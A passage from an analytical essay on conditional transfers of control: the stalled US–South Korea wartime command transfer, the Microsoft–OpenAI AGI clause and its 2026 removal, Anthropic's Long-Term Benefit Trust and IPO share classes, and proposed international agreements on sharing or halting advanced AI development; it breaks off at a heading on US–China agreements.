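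Both governments then tried to calm the dispute. An unnamed senior American official said on 20 October that the fundamental requirements had not changed but the threat was evolving faster than ever, according to The Korea Times' *US cites evolving 'threat environment' amid debate over OPCON transition* (2026). South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told parliament on 26 October that the three conditions remained the basic framework. Bahk's *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (2026) reported that he still hoped to complete the second stage and agree on a target year by the end of 2026.

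Two days later Kang met the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in the Philippines, and they postponed the annual Security Consultative Meeting to early 2027. The meeting had already slipped from October to November to December, according to The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*. In its account of the talks, South Korea promised a "timely" transfer, where earlier statements had said "expedite". The ministry denied that the new wording meant a delay. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* notes that the war against Iran and the American midterm elections also complicated the schedule, so the postponement by itself is weak evidence of stalling. But it delayed the meeting at which Kang had hoped to settle a target year.

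On 2 December Brunson said that by changed conditions he had meant "the conditions that exist in the contemporary operating environment". According to The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* (2026), he said the allies still had to meet the conditions they had agreed, but declined to say whether the American military considered the second stage complete. His explanation leaves open whether the allies will apply higher standards to the same conditions.

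Kang and Hegseth had not yet held their December meeting when Brunson spoke. Kang expected to travel to Washington later that month, probably after the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. South Korea wants the two ministers to reach an understanding on the main issues in Washington and make a final decision at the postponed annual meeting.

### Is Washington delaying, or has the threat grown?

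A condition tied to a threat can delay a transfer for years even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose taking command requires a capability of 100, and South Korea has 80 and gains 7 a year. If the standard stays fixed, South Korea qualifies in about three years. If North Korea's progress raises the standard by 5 a year, the gap closes by 2 a year and South Korea needs ten years. If the standard rises by 7 a year, South Korea never qualifies, even though it keeps getting stronger. To an outsider, this looks the same as the party in command raising the standard to keep control.

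American interests are the first reason to suspect delay. Work, who is sympathetic to many of Washington's concerns, accepts that the control rod logic has at times held up the transfer. The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026) quotes Joseph Yun, a former acting American ambassador in Seoul, as saying in November 2026 that Washington had no consensus that the conditions were ready, and that "it is never going to be ready".

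New North Korean missiles are also only weakly linked to the second stage, which reportedly tests specific capabilities that the future command needs for its missions, rather than everything the alliance has. They bear more directly on the second and third conditions. A South Korean commander would lead much the same forces as an American one, so a greater threat is an argument against the transfer only if the South Korean commander would handle it worse.

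But there is also good evidence that the threat has grown and that South Korea has been slow to prepare. In November 2025 South Korea's own minister joined Hegseth in noting the North's advancing nuclear and missile capabilities and its modernising conventional forces, helped by Russia. There had still been no certification by then, years after Han's 2020 target. Work attributes this to South Korea's failure to acquire all the required capabilities, and suggests that Seoul moved slowly because it believed it could rely on American capabilities indefinitely.

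Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, also said that the conditions "were not fixed in stone" and that the agreement lets the allies take account of changes in the security environment. In his view, the dispute arose because Seoul had brought the date forward without building up its forces any faster.

American policy does not consistently favour keeping command either. The Trump administration wants allies to do more for their own defence, and its defence strategy says South Korea can take primary responsibility for deterring the North with limited American support. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in November that Trump saw the transfer as a way to remove American troops, according to The Korea Times' *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal* (2026). If Cha is right, resistance to the transfer comes more from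 officers and officials than from the president. Yun expects the officers and officials to gain influence during Trump's last two years.

The threat and the gaps in South Korea's forces seem real enough to explain much of the delay since 2014, but they do not show that the standards demanded in October were necessary. Judging that would require knowing which items the Americans wanted to reopen and what level they now required, and US Forces Korea says it does not discuss bilateral assessments publicly, citing operational security. Washington's account would gain support if it named its new standards and held to them, while the charge of delay would be much stronger if each item South Korea passed led to another requirement. So far there is one clear case of work added after a successful test, which Seoul agreed to in 2022, and one reported attempt to reopen past results.

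Kang endorsed an assessment that South Korea could defend itself without major difficulty even if the transfer happened immediately. Vincent Brooks, a former American commander in Korea, defended the conditions by replying that a student could also claim to be able to graduate today without taking the required courses or passing the final exam. The comparison is fair about readiness, but a student does not usually face a college that can change the required courses after he has passed them and that benefits if he stays.

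The allies could have limited this problem in 2015 by agreeing that an item, once passed, stayed passed unless both governments reopened it. They could also have fixed the standards for several years at a time, or set a date on which command would transfer unless both agreed to wait. Each rule would have made it harder for the holder to delay, but might also have put a new commander in charge of forces that were no longer adequate. South Korea, with a nuclear-armed neighbour, would have suffered most of the harm from that mistake. This helps explain why an earlier government in Seoul preferred flexible conditions.

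### Why South Korea's strength has not been enough

Lee argued on 29 November that South Korea could defend itself, saying it had the world's fifth-strongest military and a defence budget about 1.5 times North Korea's annual national product, according to The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON from US* (2026). These figures compare South Korea with the North, but its bargaining position depends on what it can do if Washington refuses. A larger budget gives it little leverage over an ally whose help it still wants.

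Kim Byung-joo, a ruling-party legislator, proposed that South Korea declare that it intended to exercise wartime control independently if the talks failed. Kang did not endorse the idea. Because Lee remains commander-in-chief of South Korea's forces, he could probably withdraw them from the combined command, but he could not appoint a South Korean general to lead American troops without American consent. Acting alone might also damage the alliance, which gives the combined command its value.

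South Korea may lose some American support even if both sides agree to the transfer. Work warns that Washington could move certain capabilities elsewhere afterwards. Yun expects American troops to stay because both parties in Congress support their presence, but he thinks South Korea cannot regain control without weakening the alliance structure somewhat. Kim Jung-sup, president of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean research body, argues that waiting is also risky. Kim (2026), in *Beyond sovereignty*, expects American help in a crisis to consist mainly of air and naval forces. If so, an American-led command would increasingly depend on South Korean troops while South Korean officers gained too little experience of planning a war.

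South Korea has largely used what it can offer Washington to gain things other than wartime command. In 2025 it pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and contribute $33 billion to the cost of American forces in Korea. In return it got lower tariffs and American support on civil nuclear fuel. It could have tried to tie some of the military payments to progress on certification, as Ukraine tied its shipments of warheads to deliveries of fuel. Washington might have refused, or offered less on tariffs.

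By December 2026 the allies had begun to exchange views on an alternative with two parallel commands, one South Korean and one American, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). American troops would not have to serve under an ally's general, and the transfer might happen earlier. But South Korea would give up the leadership of the combined forces that the current plan promises. The allies would also have to revise the plan again, and some of the testing since 2019 might lose its value because it concerned a joint headquarters that would no longer exist.

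No formal talks on the idea had started. If the allies adopted it, South Korea would receive roughly the arrangement they had agreed to in 2007 and planned to put into effect in April 2012.

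## The artificial general intelligence clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised their conditions for transferring control by mutual consent, whereas the allies in Korea dispute whether anyone has revised theirs. From 2019 Microsoft had the right to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most paid work better than people. OpenAI would then have regained sole control of the most advanced systems. The companies weakened this clause in stages and dropped it in April 2026.

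### What would have returned to OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In April 2025, in a lawsuit brought by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) told the court that its one mission had always been to ensure that AGI "benefits all humanity". By 2019 the laboratory needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2019 it explained that building a product would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The licence would pay for the research but would not cover AGI itself.

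*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. Microsoft was therefore the holder of these rights and OpenAI the recipient. OpenAI's board was also the certifier, so the side that stood to gain from the trigger decided when it had occurred.

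The clause was meant to benefit the public by leaving decisions about AGI to a nonprofit board with no duty to make investors rich. It would have ended Microsoft's access to the technology, but it did not require OpenAI to share it. OpenAI could have licensed it to another company, or to Microsoft again at a higher price. Any benefit to the public therefore depended on what the board did afterwards.

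The clause also depended on whether OpenAI's board could enforce its decision. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that his company had the rights, people and computing power to continue if OpenAI disappeared. A board that could not uphold a dismissal would have had trouble cutting off its largest investor, although employees who owned shares might have supported that decision.

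### From a definition to a profit figure

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI used almost the same words in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles.

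A contract that ends valuable rights needs to define such a phrase more precisely than a charter does. Suppose jobs done entirely on a computer earn 40 per cent of all wages, and a new system outperforms people at all of them. The system does not meet the definition if physical work counts, but it does if only work that software could do counts. The parties would also have to agree on whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and on how much human supervision an autonomous system may need.

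In 2019 this vagueness probably seemed to carry little risk. OpenAI needed Microsoft's first billion dollars and its data centres, while Microsoft was giving up rights to something that might not exist for decades. By early 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI's models commercially important, and Microsoft was investing more, reportedly $10 billion. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and computers, but Microsoft now had much more to lose from a declaration.

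An agreement from that year reportedly introduced a financial test. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit.

This test was easier to apply than the definition, but it made the end of the licence depend on whether OpenAI could pay its investors in full. A system might outperform people at most work and still be far from earning $100 billion, for example because competitors had driven prices down. Microsoft would then keep its rights to technology that the original clause was written to exclude. The test also left room for argument, because a system can be able to generate profits before it has earned any, and someone would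 have to judge a forecast of its profits.

Published accounts disagree about whether the profit test replaced the older one. The Information's wording suggests that it did, while Ticong writes that either a declaration or the profit threshold could trigger the clause. The companies did not publish the 2023 agreement, so outsiders could not tell which test applied.

### The bargain of October 2025

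By 2025 OpenAI had become much less dependent on Microsoft. It said in June that its annualised revenue had reached $10 billion, and it had arranged to use Oracle's data centres. But it needed Microsoft's consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Part of a large investment led by SoftBank depended on finishing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI and Microsoft had been negotiating since at least May, according to heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules*.

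Microsoft thus had a strong position, but only for a limited time. Its existing contract ran only to 2030, and OpenAI's board might declare AGI before then, which gave Microsoft a reason to settle. Microsoft had also begun to reduce its dependence on OpenAI by adding models from Anthropic, a rival laboratory, to its office software.

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced the new terms on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models created after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the old contract had restricted.

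Besides letting OpenAI restructure, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download, and sell American national security agencies access to its models through any cloud provider.

An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. But the agreement did not count a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as research methods, so Microsoft could keep using AGI itself for years after the panel had verified it.

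| Terms | What triggers a change | Who decides | What Microsoft loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that meets the definition of AGI | OpenAI's board | Access to AGI and later systems |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Access to later systems |
| October 2025 | A declaration of AGI that experts verify | OpenAI, then the panel | Exclusive rights, revenue share and research methods |
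| April 2026 | No technical event | Nobody | Nothing because of AGI |

The panel fixed one serious defect in the clause. OpenAI had a reason to make a declaration early, because it would have freed the company from payments and exclusivity, so Microsoft could reasonably ask for an outside check. The announcement did not identify the panel's members or who would choose them.

The panel offered less protection against a late declaration, because its role was to verify OpenAI's claim to have built AGI, not to make that claim itself. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps in exchange for better commercial terms, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The arrangement protected Microsoft from a false declaration but gave the public no way to start the verification process.

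### Why the clause disappeared in April 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but two months later they abandoned both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

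Under the terms of 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, although its products still appear first on Azure. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the expert panel has also been removed and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

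By then OpenAI had an alternative to Microsoft in a pact with Amazon worth up to $50 billion. Spider's Web judged in *Microsoft nie jest już liderem. W świecie AI nastał nowy pakt* (2026) that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position and that Microsoft's shareholders would ask what their billions had bought. That may underrate what Microsoft received. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. It also no longer risked a declaration of artificial general intelligence ending OpenAI's payments to it early.

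Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had also made the old clause somewhat less important to it. If a declaration had moved $10 billion of annual profit from Microsoft to OpenAI, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake would have given it a claim on $2.7 billion of that. Microsoft would still have lost most of the money, so a fixed date was worth having. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft presented its own frontier models in June 2026. These should make it less dependent on OpenAI when the licence ends.

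OpenAI traded the clause away even though it was gaining leverage and the clause favoured it. Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025 and access to Amazon's customers in 2026 were worth more to OpenAI's business than a possible future declaration of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could make these trades because the contract gave the rights to the company and not to the people the clause was meant to help.

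### Repair or loss of a safeguard

The change can be defended as a repair because the parties had the right to amend their own contract. Neither company forced the other, and both had good lawyers. The original trigger was vague, one side controlled it, and billions of dollars depended on whether it had been met. A court might have needed years to decide whether a system outperformed people at most valuable work, while OpenAI and Microsoft continued to build data centres on conflicting assumptions. Replacing the disputed event with the dates 2030 and 2032 removed that uncertainty.

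The clause may also have been a weak safeguard from the start, because it restricted only Microsoft. OpenAI could have sold AGI to others immediately after declaring it. The new terms return some control to OpenAI without a declaration, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. If AGI arrives after 2032, Microsoft's licence will already have expired, so the removal of the clause will have made little difference to its access.

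The difference between the 2019 and 2026 terms is large if AGI arrives sooner. If OpenAI builds it at the end of 2028, the 2019 terms would have let its board exclude Microsoft at once, but the 2026 terms let Microsoft use the technology for another four years, regardless of what the board thinks is best for the public. Control of AGI may matter most in those years, because few others would have the technology.

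The clause's vagueness also cannot explain all the changes to it. An expert panel with a clearer definition would have solved the problem of a one-sided declaration, and the parties agreed on a panel in October 2025. But in the same agreement they let Microsoft keep its rights after AGI, which did nothing to clarify the trigger. Microsoft wanted that extension, and OpenAI wanted consent to its restructuring. They later removed the clause as part of a bargain over cloud sales and revenue. Commercial interests can explain both amendments, even if nobody decided that the safeguard was unnecessary.

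The people the clause was meant to protect had no say in either bargain. Under American contract law, an outsider can generally enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give it that right, and courts rarely find that they intended to give it to the public at large. Nobody outside the two companies had a claim under this contract comparable to that of the Ukrainian government, which could at least complain in its own name when Russia broke its promises.

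OpenAI's nonprofit arguably represented the public. Its directors had a duty to the mission, and the restructuring made it a major shareholder in the company. But its board and the company's had largely the same members, and the company wanted the deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, were more independent. They let the restructuring proceed in October 2025 after negotiating conditions, mainly on the nonprofit's control of the company and on safety oversight. The April 2026 amendment was a commercial contract and did not require another restructuring for them to review.

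The repair argument therefore justifies changing the trigger, which badly needed work, but not extending Microsoft's rights beyond AGI. That extension removed the clause's main promise. It is harder to say how much the public lost, because the clause only moved power to a board that had already struggled to use it. A stronger clause would have required the parties to get consent from someone with no stake in either company before amending it.

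### Anthropic's trustees have a vote

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to give the public interest that kind of representative. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a body of experts that would gain power until it chose a majority of the board.

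According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the trust elects rises at certain dates and funding amounts, and the trust had to have a majority within four years. These milestones don't depend on a definition of AGI, and they are much easier to verify than a claim about what a machine can do. They also increase the trust's power as the company grows, whereas the AGI clause was to take effect all at once, at the end.

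Anthropic announced that the trust gained its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The company carried out the transfer within its deadline, even though it had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world. By 7 October, however, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

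Amendments normally need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But Anthropic called the trust an experiment and added a "failsafe" that lets sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rise as the trust gains power. loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large a majority is needed to overrule the trustees, who are supposed to represent them.

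In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the offering would change who holds power alongside the trust. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its right to choose a majority of directors, and the seven co-founders receive a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the same division in a revised prospectus.

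Investors who bought shares could not outvote the founders, so the new structure would shield the company from much of the financial pressure the trust was created to resist. It would also concentrate power in the founders. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees would vote using another special class of shares, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they had pledged to charity. This may make them less interested in profit, but they would still be voting on who supervises their own employer.

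The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, while the trust's share has no end date. The trust should therefore matter more after most of the founders have left. Anthropic has also planned for the trust to lose its share. Even a new owner with no commitment to the company's mission would find directors bound by its public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

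The trustees change often. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and by late October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original five. The other trustees at that time were a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. thezvi considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' formal power is also indirect. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not stop the release themselves.

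## Proposed agreements between states on sharing control of advanced AI

States that agreed to share control of advanced AI would have no authority above them to enforce the agreement, whereas governments and courts can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to a contract. The states might have to honor their agreement just when one of them had become strong enough to ignore the others.

In most of the earlier cases, the stronger party still had something to lose by refusing to carry out the agreement, as China did with Hong Kong's business. Advanced AI might remove that restraint by giving a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep that position. Its rivals could no longer punish it, and it would not need their cooperation. If an agreement required a state to share control once it had built AGI, building AGI might also give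 that state the power to refuse.

### Could one state get that far ahead?

Researchers dispute whether such an advantage is possible. The argument that it is possible starts with the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says these systems might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. It also estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) says a large enough gap in economic development would probably cause a gap in military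 power.

Sceptics can reply that better software does not quickly give a country power over others. Armies and factories take years to re-equip, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt even very useful technologies slowly. Rivals can also steal models or copy methods, which would shorten the lead. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines could still threaten terrible damage unless AI made it possible to find all the submarines.

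Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage depends on whether it advances research much faster than rivals can copy the results, and on whether it can defeat nuclear deterrence. Neither side of this debate can test its view in advance. But the possibility can affect what governments sign even if they think it unlikely, because even a small chance of losing everything to a rival is a reason to distrust that rival's promise.

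### What an equal split would be worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) assumes that a decisive advantage is possible and examines what two rivals would gain by agreeing, before they know who will win, to share power. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning. The winner ends with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

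Both countries value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. The gamble gives each country an even chance of either amount, so it is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no reason to split. Two governments that cared only about having more than each other would also have nothing to trade. Bostrom notes that many actors have such positional preferences, which greater wealth for everyone does not satisfy. Logarithmic utility is more plausible for a government that mainly wants security and prosperity, since 5,000 units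 might provide nearly as much of either as 10,000.

### The winner's temptation

Suppose the two countries agree to an equal split and the United States then wins. It has 5,000 units if it keeps the agreement and 10,000 if it breaks it. To remove the gain from breaking it, a penalty that was certain to be imposed would have to destroy at least half of the 10,000 units. Forethought does not calculate this penalty, but it follows from its figures. The other country would have the most reason to impose the penalty, but after a breach it would have only 1 unit left.

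The winner would be easier to deter if a breach might fail. On the logarithmic scale, 5,000 units are worth 3.70. If failure leaves the winner with 1 unit, which is worth 0, an attempt to take everything is worth 4 times its chance of success. The United States would then attempt a breach only if it was more than about 92 per cent sure of success, so a large lead alone would not be enough to make it break this agreement.

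Negotiators could also reduce the winner's temptation to renege by promising the loser less. If the winner kept 8,000 units and the loser received 2,000, the agreement would be worth as much to each country beforehand as a guaranteed 4,000 units, still forty times the value of the gamble. A penalty that destroyed a fifth of the winner's resources would then be enough to remove any gain from breaking the agreement.

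### The case for agreeing early

Forethought argues that two countries should make such an agreement as soon as they can, because the gains shrink as the likely winner becomes clear. The surplus in this table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives the least it would accept in place of the gamble.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
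|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 per cent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95 per cent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99 per cent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting reduces the expected surplus even if one country is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and news next year is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 per cent. The surplus today is 8,409 units. It would rise to 9,353 at 70 per cent and fall to 6,016 at 90 per cent, an average of 7,685. The leading country still has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the trailing country can offer it a larger share to settle now.

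Forethought also gives an impartial reason for such an agreement. If one state wins everything, its rulers can impose their values on everyone, and people have no rival system to compare it with or move to. An agreement between two powers would preserve some variety, though other countries might have no say in how control is divided.

Early agreement makes the commitment problem worse in one respect, because the uncertainty that produces generous terms for the eventual loser also gives the eventual winner more to gain from a breach. At even odds, the countries would probably choose something close to an equal split, and the winner could later roughly double its share by breaking the agreement. If the United States had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would accept no less than 91 per cent of the resources, so a breach would increase its holdings by at most a tenth. Forethought recognises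 that enforcement is the main obstacle, and says it is fairly unsure whether such an agreement is possible but "more hopeful than not".

### The risks of a permanent bargain and of a deadline

An early agreement might also be unwise, because leaders would be dividing resources whose uses they did not yet understand and could not easily undo a mistake. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich.

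Forethought suggests safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals, such as limiting how much of their future resources people can commit and letting an arbitrator cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known. Between states, such a cancellation clause would help a rising party get out of a deal, because it could claim that its earlier government had misjudged the bargain. The clause would give it a better legal case than the doctrine of changed circumstances does.

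In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, looked for legal tools that would let people settle some questions before advanced AI arrives and leave others to later decision-makers, within limits fixed in advance. For example, two states might fix their shares now and let a panel decide later which new resources the agreement covers. Leaving some questions open would reduce the risk of locking in ignorant decisions. But tools from contract law normally rely on a court that can enforce the limits, so they would help companies more than two rival states.

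An end date is a simpler way to limit the damage of a bad bargain. Forethought suggests that the first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with talks on the rest near the end of that period. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

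If an agreement sets a date for renegotiation, the country that is stronger when the talks begin will get better terms. Each country would know this and might race to build more powerful AI before that date, which might cause the original agreement to collapse. If AI made the leader's advantage grow, a planned renegotiation would also help the weaker side much less than it helped Intelsat's European members. Setting a date for new talks is therefore safest when the agreement also limits what each country can build in the meantime.

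### A joint project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own, and the joint project would own the models it built.

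The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, so the United States could in some circumstances make even major decisions alone. Companies may buy some or all of a further 23 per cent of the shares, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the votes attached to those shares did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough for a major decision under the treaty text.

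These would be interim terms. The members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years after the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had been developed. But amending the treaty is a major decision, so it would require American votes, and the draft does not say what happens if the members miss the deadline. The United States could therefore keep the interim terms by rejecting every alternative, as it could have done at Intelsat.

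The other founders would have the most leverage at the start, when they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. That threat would weaken if AGI helped the United States replace those supplies. The proposal therefore gives the founders technical means to stop the project if the United States tries to take it over. It offers China much less. China could join only later, as a minor member, or stay outside and receive some benefits if it stopped training advanced models.

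### Shares in a company that a government could seize

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. He argues that this would be more inclusive than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership.

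Foreign investors would receive a claim on profits, and in some cases votes, when they bought their shares. As in Hong Kong, the important conditions would apply after the transfer. The company's host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier political targets than arms manufacturers, because they might make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses elsewhere.

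This is another case of the obsolescing bargain, with the world's strongest state as the host. But a company that had built AGI might be able to fund its own growth, and foreign shareholders would then have no further investment to withhold.

Bostrom hopes that domestic politics would protect them. If many influential Americans owned shares, they would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure. This might discourage confiscation, but would do less to stop the government from keeping the most capable systems for its own forces and banning their export. A foreign government could then receive every dividend it was due and still fall behind militarily. Bostrom accepts that rivals might continue their own programmes for this reason, even if they trusted the United States to respect their property.

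### An agreement to stop before there is a winner

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft agreement in November 2025. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, because they believe nobody yet knows how to keep it under control. The halt might last for decades.

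The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Both countries would give up sole authority over their largest computers, and the United States would also give up its lead, but neither would hand AI to the other.

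The draft would also restrict research. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a laboratory could train it without telling anyone.

This approach is meant to keep either country from becoming strong enough to break the agreement, so it addresses the commitment problem more directly than a promise to share power afterwards. But it is the hardest of the three proposals to get governments to accept, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

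The same difficulty arises when someone proposes to lift the halt. The suggested conditions include years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expert consensus, and a globally monitored project to continue development. As with South Korea's wartime command, officials could disagree in good faith about whether these conditions had been met, or use that disagreement to get what they wanted. A country could also leave early and, since the chips would still exist, might resume development quickly. The draft concedes that leaders may one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

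| Proposal | What passes, and to whom | When | Who could later refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style project | Development of advanced AI, to a joint body with an American majority | At the start, with permanent terms due after AGI | The United States, by blocking new terms |
| Open global investment | Claims on profits and some votes, to foreign shareholders | When they buy shares | The host government, by seizure, taxes or export bans |
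| Halt on superintelligence | Authority over large-scale training, to a council led by the United States and China | When the agreement takes effect, until the council's members are satisfied that development is safe | Either power, by leaving or by cheating in secret |

The first two proposals leave most control with the United States. That makes them easier for an American government to sign, but other countries would depend heavily on American restraint once AGI existed.

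### What the United States and China have agreed

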